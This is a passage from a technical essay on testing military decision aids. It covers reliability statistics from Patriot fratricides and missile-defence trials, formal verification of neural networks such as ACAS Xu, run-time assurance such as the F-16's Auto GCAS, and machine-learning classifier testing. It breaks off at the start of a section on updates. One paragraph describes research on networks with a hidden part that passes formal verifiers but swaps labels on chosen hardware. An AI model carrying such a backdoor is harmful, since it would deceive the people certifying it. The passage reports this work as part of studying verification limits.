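| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
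|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The figures in the middle column are roughly three divided by the failure rate, so showing a failure rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many trials. A system that is 99.9% reliable can still fail such a test, because it has about a one-in-four chance of at least one failure in 299 trials.

Live missile-defence trials are far fewer than these numbers require. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 112 attempts since 2001 to destroy a target by direct impact, across four programmes, of which 92 succeeded. Even 112 successes by one unchanged system would support a reliability of only about 97%. The best individual record in the list, 16 hits in 16 attempts by the THAAD interceptor, supports 83%. The system that defends the US homeland made 19 attempts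 in about 20 years, and at that rate 299 trials would take about three centuries. Inside Defense, a trade publication, later reported another test of that system after a pause of nearly five years.

DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* lists 22 test events for fiscal year 2025, and forces fired interceptors at targets in only three. The one Patriot firing tested a new software build against a single manoeuvring stand-in for an enemy aircraft. DOT&E notes elsewhere that range safety, cost, security and logistics all limit live testing. Interceptor tests are also poorly suited to finding false alarms, because testers cannot safely fill the sky with friendly aircraft and fire if the computer mislabels one.

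### Two fratricides in eleven engagements

Patriot's 18% fratricide rate in 2003 is based on even fewer events. Hawley counted 11 engagements, but other counts may also be reasonable. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", so there may have been at least 15 volleys. Some could have been second shots at the same missile, so the total depends on what one counts as an engagement.

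Two fratricides in 11 engagements establish little about the underlying rate. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3% to 51.8%. If the true rate were 2.3%, the probability of two or more fratricides in 11 engagements would be 2.5%. If it were 51.8%, the probability of two or fewer would also be 2.5%. If the correct total is 15 engagements, the estimated rate falls to 13% and the interval becomes 1.7% to 40.5%.

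Even these wide intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the engagements were independent and conditions stayed constant. In fact, commanders changed the launchers' status after the first shootdown, and that change contributed to the second.

Two mistakes were still enough to justify action, since firing even 2.3% of shots at one's own side would be alarming. Showing that a repair had worked would be much harder. If a modified Patriot went through 11 engagements without a fratricide, the upper 95% confidence limit on its fratricide rate would be 24%, higher than the rate that prompted the repair.

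### How many alarms are real

A crew facing an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on the detection rate *d* (the share of threats that set off an alarm), the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*, the share of all tracks that are threats. Real alarms make up *d* × *b* of all tracks and false alarms make up *f* × (1 − *b*), so

P(real threat, given an alarm) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

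Suppose an aid detects 99% of threats and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless tracks, and one in every 10,000 tracks is a threat. Among a million tracks, 100 are threats, and the aid detects 99 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 tracks. About 9% of its alarms (99 of 1,099) are therefore real, and a crew that fired on every alarm would usually be firing at a harmless track.

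In a heavy attack, if one track in 100 is a threat, 91% of this imaginary aid's alarms would be real. If friendly tracks outnumbered enemy ones by 4,000 to 1, the Defense Science Board's ratio for Iraq in 2003, about 20% would be real. A crew that learned to trust the aid during a raid could therefore trust it far too much when threats are rare.

By the same formula, if one track in 10,000 is a threat, nine in ten alarms will be real only if the aid raises a false alarm on about one in 91,000 harmless tracks. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes roughly 272,000 harmless tracks with no false alarms. That is feasible because testers can run the aid on recorded air traffic without firing anything. Measuring missed threats is harder because it requires realistic hostile tracks, and few real ones exist.

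### The argument that testing cannot be enough

Civil aviation sets much stricter requirements. The most quoted allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, and two papers argue that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets such a standard.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the binomial model used above. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if running 10,000 copies at once. One failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

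The first of two possible ways round this is to find and fix bugs, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other way to avoid very long tests is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, they will fail together only once in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program shared far more errors than they would have if they failed independently. Testers cannot rule out rare shared errors without running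 those long tests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software versions share errors partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. An unusual flight path could likewise cause errors in two classifiers that use the same radar track, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent classifiers.

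Their main argument is Bayesian, meaning that it treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure,

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has been observed to run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and a one-in-eleven chance of running another 10,000. To have an even chance of running a billion more, it would need to have been observed for a billion hours without failing.

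Littlewood and Strigini also give data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

Few military decision aids need to meet an airliner's standard. As Littlewood and Strigini note, armed forces often accept more risk from a system's own faults in return for more protection against the enemy. A crew with no better option could reasonably accept an aid that is right 99% of the time. The difficulty of proving reliability by testing matters more when an aid makes a very large number of judgements, as Patriot may have done in 2003. Showing an error rate of one in a million would take about three million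 error-free observations.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### When the assumptions fail

The zero-failure formula assumes that trials are independent. A thousand tracks recorded on one afternoon share the same radar, weather and flight routes, so they may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent trials. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per session and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same session. For 3,000 trials in 30 sessions of 100, with a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, which leaves about 275 effective trials.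 Zero failures would then demonstrate a reliability of slightly under 99%, rather than the 99.9% that 3,000 independent trials would demonstrate.

Trials also have to resemble use. A thousand one-hour tests would probably all have missed the Patriot clock error at Dhahran, which grew the longer the system ran. More often, the mix of easy and hard cases differs between testing and use. Suppose a classifier mislabels 0.1% of ordinary friendly tracks but 5% of those from aircraft with faulty IFF. If aircraft with faulty IFF make up 1% of the test tracks, the overall error rate is 0.15%. If they make up 20% in a war, the same software has an error rate of 1.1%. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and use the result to predict its reliability in another. Testers can at least report a separate error rate for each group, so that a commander who knows the local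 mix can work out the overall rate.

An opponent can deliberately make the cases a system fails on more common than they were in testing. A classifier that failed only against one flight profile, found in 0.5% of test tracks, would have about a 22% chance of getting through 299 random trials without an error. If the enemy discovered the profile and used it every time, the classifier's reliability would fall from 99.5% to zero.

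Random sampling protects poorly against this. A deliberate search for weak points can reveal a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't estimate the error rate in use. Such a search also depends on test targets that resemble the enemy's current weapons. DOT&E has warned since fiscal year 2021 that adversaries develop threats faster than testers develop targets and threat models, and it wants adjustable targets so testers can explore variations quickly.

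### What an update does to old results

The formula also assumes that every trial tests the same system. Suppose a developer completes 300 trials without a failure but spreads them evenly over ten versions. Strictly, only the 30 trials on the current version count as evidence for it, and they support a reliability of about 90% instead of 99%.

If testers correct a fault during a test and then strike the failure from the record, they wrongly count the old version's successes as evidence for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much harm a bad fix could do. The only direct way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time. In some large systems that had already been fixed many times, another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

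Testers need not discard all earlier results after every small change. Correcting a spelling on a menu, for example, does not change how a classifier identifies aircraft. Engineers can examine which functions a change affects and run old recordings through both versions. If the outputs match, the earlier results keep some of their value for those situations. Earlier results are harder to reuse after a machine-learning model is retrained, because retraining can change the model's response to any input.

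Replays are also limited when an aid directs the radar or influences the crew, because a new version might have led to different recorded data. A recording cannot show what the radar would have detected if pointed elsewhere, so testers need a simulator or another live trial.

Frequent updates can therefore leave too little time to test each version with enough live trials. A team that can run only 30 live trials between releases will never complete the 299 needed to support a claim of 99% reliability for a single version. It has to justify reusing evidence from earlier versions, find another source of evidence, or claim lower reliability.

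### Ways to need fewer live trials

A Bayesian tester can count relevant knowledge from before the test. In the simplest version, earlier tests of a similar system might count as 40 failure-free trials, so the new system would need only 19 more to reach 59. But the tester has to justify the figure of 40, which might be too optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose previous *n* products all met their requirement. With no other knowledge, they put the probability that the next product will meet its requirement at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and even that figure assumes the new product resembles the old ones.

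Prior evidence can also count against a system. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice during a field evaluation in March 2000, and that another exercise in April 2002 had simulated engagements of friendly forces. A Bayesian commander in 2003 should have considered these results before trusting the hostile symbol. Judging how much the results should have changed the commander's view would require the numbers of exercises and friendly tracks, but a few errors in realistic trials can be strong evidence against a claim of very high reliability.

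Simulation offers many more trials. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the first failure in 16 days even at airliner levels of reliability. Engagement decisions are rare compared with the constant calculations in flight-control software, which makes them better suited to accelerated testing. But testers also have to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it and limits how much time simulation can save.

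More runs do nothing to correct an inaccurate simulator either:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of real cases in which the aid fails but the simulation shows success

A million simulated runs can estimate the first term on the right very precisely, but they provide no information about the second. Showing that the second term is below 1% by comparing simulated with live results would take 299 live trials without such a disagreement. Engineers can check parts of a simulator for less money, for instance by comparing its radar echoes with measured ones. A good simulator can also test many software versions, which makes it a better investment than repeating every live trial after each update.

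The Missile Defense Agency uses flight tests partly to supply data for its simulations. DOT&E reports that independent reviewers have been accrediting the agency's models faster, but that Patriot still has no accredited model. Until it has one, even a large number of simulated Patriot successes should carry limited weight.

Sequential testing saves trials by checking the evidence after each one instead of fixing the total in advance. Suppose testers want to distinguish a good system that is 99% reliable from a bad one that is 90% reliable, and tolerate a 5% risk of either mistake. Under a standard sequential rule, they accept the system after 31 successes in a row. One failure adds about 25 successes to the requirement, and they reject the system if it fails twice within the first 19 trials.

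Testers save trials mostly by stopping early when a system is bad. A good system still needs 31 clean trials, slightly more than the 29 the zero-failure formula requires to support a claim of 90% reliability. Testers have to choose the stopping rule beforehand, because if they stop whenever the results look good, they will accept too many bad systems.

Narrowing the claim to an operating envelope makes the trials more representative. A developer might claim 99% reliability only against certain missile types, with working IFF and fewer than a set number of tracks. That claim still needs 299 failure-free trials, but they no longer have to cover every kind of conflict. Users who want separate assurance for each part of a wide envelope would need many more trials. Four regions, three kinds of weather and two traffic levels make 24 combinations, and 299 trials for each would come to 7,176. Littlewood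 and Strigini warn against interpolating between tested points to cover untested combinations.

A narrow claim also depends on someone noticing when conditions no longer fit it. On Gettysburg, a rule that allowed the crew to use the aid only when IFF was working would not have helped unless the ship could detect the fault and alert the watch team.

Commanders can also arrange operations so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. If crews know where the corridors are and hold fire against tracks inside them, a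 corridor can protect a pilot whose IFF has failed. Corridors need testing too, because a damaged aircraft may stray outside one, and an enemy who learns the route may fly down it.

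## Mathematical proof and automatic safety limits

A program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried. Formal verification either proves mathematically that the program never breaks a given rule within a stated range of inputs, or finds an input on which it does. Run-time assurance puts a simple guard between the program and the machine it controls, in case the program errs. Both methods have had successes in aviation, but they work only if someone can write down exactly what must not happen.

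### Proving a rule about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. When another aircraft comes near, it gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or right (3 degrees per second). Engineers first stored the right advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Neural networks trained to replace the table took up less than three megabytes, but nobody could inspect them entry by entry. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving properties of a prototype of these networks.

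The system uses seven inputs: the distance to the intruder (ρ), its direction (θ), its heading relative to the drone's (ψ), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The engineers limited the last two inputs to nine and five values, respectively, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has 300 internal units and scores every advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

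Earlier testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so no number of encounters can cover them all. One rule that Katz and colleagues wanted to prove was that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never reports "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the rule is

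for all inputs with 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960:

score(clear of conflict) > lowest score among the four turns

The solver searches this range for an input that breaks the rule. If it can show that none exists, it has proved that the rule holds across the range. If it finds one, engineers can examine the counterexample.

The difficulty lies in the 300 units. Each adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not, a function called ReLU:

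ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

If the case for each unit were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It temporarily allows some units to violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often rules out one of the cases.

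A toy network shows how the splitting works. Let *y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1, and suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never reaches 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so adding the limits shows only that *y* is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the first term into two cases. If *x* is positive, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first term is zero and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. This proves that *y* never reaches 1.5. If the engineer had claimed that *y* never reaches 0.9, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as *x* = 0.95.

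On the real networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. Katz and colleagues proved the head-on rule for all 42 networks they checked it on, in about eight hours of computing. The solver ran out of time on some other rules. In one case it found an input where a network gave neither of the two permitted advisories. Simulations had already shown a similar disagreement with the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

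Thirty-five networks broke another rule, which stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks tended to repeat their previous advisory, which the researchers report later turned out to be acceptable. The fault was in the rule, so people still have to validate the specification that a solver uses to verify a network.

The proof of the head-on rule also shows only that the network will not report "clear of conflict", not that following its advice prevents a collision. At those speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in under a second, and in that time even a strong turn changes the drone's heading by less than three degrees. To show that the advice prevents collisions, Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate analysis of how the aircraft move.

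### Larger networks, narrower claims

Solvers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu rule and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the rule held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The original checks had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished.

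Tools can now also handle far larger networks, but usually for a much weaker kind of rule. For an image classifier, this is local robustness: the label stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount *ε*. In symbols,

label(*x*′) = label(*x*) for every image *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* at every pixel *i*

A proof that an image classifier will give the same label to a photograph of a vehicle and to near copies of that photograph applies only to those images. It does not show that the label is correct, and a commander cannot use it to predict how the classifier will label the same vehicle from another side or under a camouflage net.

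| Network | Parameters | Result of the competition's overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | none proved and 36 disproved, out of 45 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 proved and 38 disproved, out of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 proved, out of 18 |

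The table shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved every claim about the largest network but only around three-fifths of the claims about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Recognizing traffic signs is probably the closest task to a military classifier's, and the results are discouraging. For 36 of the 45 claims, the tool found a small change to the image that altered the label.

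Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but the network may still be inaccurate. Ladner and colleagues list one classifier of small everyday images that labels 84% of test images correctly and provably keeps the right label on 66% when pixel values change by up to 2/255 of their range. For a similar network trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. A network this inaccurate would be a poor choice for a targeting aid, even with a proof of its robustness.

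The provers are software too, and can be wrong. The winner gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main contest, gave 94. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than any other tool. Those results may be correct, but the designers of that test set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false result would be hard to catch. The organisers eventually want each tool to output its proof so that another program can check it.

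### The gap between the proof and the computer

Most of these proofs concern an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. The computer in a drone or a radar van rounds its results, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the answer. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer working in single precision can get 0 if it adds the 1 first, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

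Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that someone could deliberately exploit the difference between the idealised network a verifier checks and the network as it runs on real hardware. They built networks with a hidden part that reacts to the precision or order of the calculations. The idealised network behaves well, so a verifier approves it, but the same network can swap its labels on the chosen hardware. The attack worked against every verifier they tested. The attacker must know which computer the network will run on, as a military supplier normally would.

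Ordinary rounding can also cause problems without malicious intent, as the Patriot clock at Dhahran showed. To allow for it, the competition's referees check every claimed counterexample on a fixed software version and tolerate small differences in the output, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently on another system. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as a possible way to obtain proofs that hold in practice. Until a proof covers the installed version, testers need to run that version on the hardware it will use.

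### Run-time assurance step by step

Run-time assurance needs proof only for a small part of a system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called Simplex, which works as follows:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor measures the machine's state and looks for an imminent breach of a safety limit.
3. A switching rule decides whether to pass on the command.
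4. If it does not, a simple, verified backup controller takes over and brings the machine back to safety.

The switching rule has to act before the machine reaches the limit, while the backup can still save it. If *x* is the present state and *u* the proposed command, a suitable rule is

accept *u* only if the backup, starting from the state that *u* leads to, would stay within the safety limit

Suppose the backup could save the aircraft now. The rule accepts a command from the untrusted controller only if the backup could still save the aircraft afterward. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. By repeating this argument at every step, engineers can show that the aircraft stays safe whatever commands the untrusted controller issues, without examining how that controller works.

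*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup doesn't need advance proof either, because checks during operation can replace that proof. The system can, for example, keep the last recovery plan that passed a safety check and use it whenever a new plan fails. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

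However, the guarantee depends on an accurate prediction. If the aircraft responds more slowly than predicted, or a sensor reports the wrong height, the backup may start too late. Engineers can add a safety margin for errors whose size they know.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-known military success of this approach. Before it was introduced, the US Air Force estimated that 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of F-16 losses came from pilots flying controllable aircraft into the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This can happen when a pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn or misjudges a dive at night.

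In this system the pilot is the untrusted controller. Software monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g. The system contains no machine learning (*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, 2023).

Because the manoeuvre is always the same, software can work out how much height it needs. For an aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle *γ* over flat ground, with a roll lasting *t* seconds, a rough estimate is

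height needed ≈ *v* *t* sin *γ* + *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / 4*g*

The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost during the pull-up. The 4 is the 5 g of the pull-up minus the 1 g that offsets gravity. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, with a one-second roll, the aircraft needs about 100 + 137 = 237 metres to recover. It loses 100 metres of height per second, so the recovery must begin no later than about 2.4 seconds before impact. In hilly country, the software would also have to compare the predicted path with the terrain ahead and leave a margin for errors.

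F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that took over during a deliberate low pass could ruin an attack or even cause an accident. Pilots would soon want to switch it off. The designers therefore gave priority to not interfering with pilots. They made the system wait until after a human pilot would have pulled up, accepting that the recovery would be tighter, and added hardware and software checks on every request to manoeuvre.

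Engineers call an unneeded takeover a nuisance activation. Testers can look for nuisance activations by having pilots fly low passes that they consider safe and recording whether the system intervenes. They can check for the opposite error, a late or missed takeover, by flying towards the ground, or towards an imaginary surface set safely above it, and recording how much height is left after the recovery. They can measure both outcomes in metres and seconds. The Air Force's 416th Flight Test Squadron tested the system in flight before the service began installing it, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the squadron later tested fixes for problems that units found in the field.

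The automatic ground collision avoidance system entered the F-16 fleet in 2013 or 2014, depending on the source. By an early count, it had saved four pilots. By 2023, the total was 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. The system remains in service. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows a technician in New Mexico working on its components in March 2026.

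These figures count only successes. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent, and judging the burden on pilots would require the number of nuisance activations. But the evidence for each rescue is stronger than the evidence for most military software. The recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading, so analysts can use physics to work out what would have happened if it had not pulled up.

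Machine-learning software has also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board monitored the software and could take over. A safe flight is therefore evidence for the software and the pilots together, and supports only a limited claim about an aircraft with no one on board. The tests also left out the identification problem that defeated the Patriot crews, because everyone knew before take-off which aircraft was the opponent.

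### Why "hostile" is harder than "too low"

An aircraft's height above the ground is a physical quantity, and an altimeter and a map can supply it. Whether a track is hostile depends on who is flying it and what they intend, and a radar measures neither. Suppose a classifier receives a track's speed, rate of descent and IFF reply, and that a friendly jet with a dead transponder and an enemy missile happen to produce the same values. The classifier is a function, so it has to give both the same label:

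if *x*(friendly jet) = *x*(missile), then label(*x*(friendly jet)) = label(*x*(missile))

One of the two labels will be wrong, and no better training or cleverer proof can change that.

Engineers could still prove useful rules about such a classifier, for example that a valid IFF reply never raises a track's threat score. The verification competition already includes rules of this form, such as one requiring a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts to move its estimate in the right direction when its inputs worsen. But the Tornado over Kuwait gave no valid reply, so the IFF rule would not have protected it. A proof also covers only the range of inputs that engineers specify, and the National Academies committee is certain that fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data.

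The designers of Auto GCAS could also avoid most of the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. Pilots normally pull up well before the last possible moment, which leaves a gap where the system can act without interfering with them. Friendly and hostile tracks have no such gap because their threat scores can overlap.

A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. For an F-16 about to hit the ground, pulling up is almost always better than continuing. An air defence crew has no equivalent. Holding fire is safe if the track is a friendly Tornado but may be fatal if it is a missile, so the right fallback depends on what the track is, which the crew does not know.

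### Parts of an engagement that a guard can limit

Some firing rules do not depend on anyone's intent. A guard can compare a proposed intercept's position with a map of no-fire zones, check that the target is at a permitted altitude, and count the missiles left in the launcher. If a command breaks a rule, the guard blocks it, whatever the classifier's confidence. Refusing to fire is a clear fallback for these rules, although it may leave the battery exposed. Engineers can verify such a guard because it only compares a few numbers.

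Most research on run-time assurance for self-driving vehicles aims to protect the vehicle itself, by preventing collisions or keeping it on the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that also checks whether a high-level command would take the vehicle into a restricted region or leave too little of its budget to finish the mission. In missile defense, the restricted region is comparable to a no-fire zone and the budget to a stock of interceptors. The analogy is limited because a car that refuses a command can usually stop, but refusing a command to fire an interceptor does not stop the incoming missile.

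Ammunition limits are the simplest to check. Suppose a battery has 16 interceptors, fires two at each target and must keep four in reserve unless an officer releases them. A faulty classifier could then start at most six engagements before a person had to intervene. The limit caps the damage but does not make any of those six engagements more likely to be right. Allowing fewer engagements would protect friendly aircraft better but leave the battery weaker against a large salvo, so commanders would have to set the limit to suit the expected attack.

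No-fire zones are hard to enforce because a missile can leave the path the guard approved. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, a Patriot battery fired at a false track, and the interceptor's seeker found a real aircraft nearby. A guard that checked only the planned intercept point could have allowed that shot. To prevent it, the guard would have to check everywhere the seeker might lead the missile, which would enlarge the blocked area and leave more gaps in the defence.

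The map also has to be current. In the Truman strike group, the airspace defense plan had not reached every unit before Gettysburg fired on friendly jets. A guard loaded with an old plan would protect the wrong airspace even if it enforced that plan perfectly. Within the area where firing is allowed, the guard does not identify who is friendly, so the crew still depends on the classifier and on whatever its testers learned about its errors.

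## Testing machine-learning models and AI agents before use

During development, testers can choose a classifier's inputs, know the right answers and repeat trials easily, so this is the best time to learn about its errors. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook advises US government test teams on how to do so. When it appeared, the armed services had not published procedures for approving machine-learning models or the data used to build them, so two programmes could follow its advice and still apply different standards.

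A classifier might search infrared images from a drone for mobile missile launchers. A launcher can drive away minutes after firing, so an officer has little time to check each label.

### A classifier from requirement to retest

Testers start by stating the operating envelope. "Finds launchers in poor weather" is too vague to test. A testable version might be "finds at least 95% of launchers when visibility exceeds two kilometres, and mislabels no more than one lorry in 1,000". The envelope would also list the drone's height, the time of day, the terrain and the types of launcher.

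A high score can mislead if testers choose the wrong measure. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, a classifier that never labels a vehicle a launcher is 99.9% accurate. Testers therefore also report recall, the share of launchers the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its "launcher" labels that are right. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose contract rewards a high detection rate. Developers would train it to avoid missing attacks above almost all else, and it might raise so many false alarms that nobody could use it. Testers should find out what the developer trained the software to maximise and what the contractor is paid for.

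Developers commonly keep 10 to 30% of their examples out of training, and they may reserve part of this held-out set for outside testers. A drone circling one launcher produces thousands of almost identical frames, and if a program splits them at random, the test set will contain near copies of the training images. Holding out whole flights or whole sites gives a more realistic result.

Held-out data also lose value with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 versions that all truly find 97% of launchers, and their errors on 1,000 test images are unrelated, the best version will score about 98% by luck alone. Testing the chosen version on data the developer has never seen protects against this error.

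Real images of enemy launchers are scarce, so developers may add artificial ones to the training data. A model trained on artificial images will work in the field only if those images share the patterns that matter in real ones, and usually nobody knows beforehand which patterns those are. If every artificial launcher has a slightly sharper outline than a real one, the model may learn to rely on sharp outlines to identify launchers.

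Now suppose testers run the classifier on 1,000 held-out images, each showing one launcher:

| Condition | Images | Launchers found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Clear night | 200 | 194 | 97% |
| Rain | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Blowing dust | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 972 | 97.2% |

The classifier easily meets a 95% requirement, but in dust it misses more launchers than it finds. The ten dust images hardly affect the average, and if the classifier had missed the launcher in every one, it would still have scored 96.8%. In a desert where half the images were taken in dust and half on clear days, it would find about 70% of launchers.

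Ten images are also too few to establish how bad the problem is, since the exact 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 10 is 12% to 74%. The testers need more dust images before they can decide whether to retrain the model or exclude dust from the envelope. If nobody had recorded the weather, the six misses would have looked random, and the testers would not have known they had this choice to make.

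Even a detailed table leaves out cases that lie between its rows, and the model may still fail in them. According to the Department of Defense, automated tools can search these cases for failures, but they need a simulator already approved for that purpose.

#### Confidence scores

Many classifiers attach a score to each label, and an officer in a hurry will probably read 0.9 as "90% sure". That reading is correct only if the classifier is calibrated:

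P(launcher | score = *p*) = *p*

To check whether a classifier's confidence scores are accurate, testers group images with similar scores. Of 200 images scored at about 0.9 for containing a launcher, roughly 180 should contain one. If only 130 do, the classifier is overconfident.

A calibrated classifier can become badly calibrated without any change to its software. Suppose half the test images showed launchers and half showed lorries. A score of 0.9 then means that a launcher is nine times as likely as a lorry to produce that score. If only one vehicle in 100 in the field is a launcher, and the vehicles otherwise look the same as in the test,

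P(launcher | score = 0.9) = (9 × 1) / (9 × 1 + 99) ≈ 8%

The officer would still see 0.9 on the screen. Developers can correct the score if they know how common launchers are, but in a war they may have to guess.

#### Weather, decoys and jamming

To measure robustness to weather, testers could add more and more artificial haze to the launcher images and record how quickly recall falls. Real dust may change how warm a vehicle looks against the ground, so they also need some real dusty images to check the artificial ones. The Department of Defense separates the robustness of a model from that of the whole system. A model's worst errors may occur in conditions that are rare on the mission, which commanders might accept, or at moments that decide whether the mission succeeds.

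Decoys need separate trials because an opponent designs them to imitate a launcher's visible features. A wooden launcher with a heater inside might look the same as a real one on an infrared camera. Testers can build decoys, film them with the actual sensor and report the percentage that the classifier labels as launchers. If the percentage is high, the aid probably needs a second sensor or more time to observe the object.

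Jamming damages the data before the classifier receives them. Interference with the drone's radio link can freeze the picture or remove parts of it, and false satellite-navigation signals can put a correct label in the wrong place on the map. Testers can replay such faults and check whether the software warns its user, because a classifier that keeps giving confident labels for a frozen picture is more dangerous than one that stops.

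#### After an update

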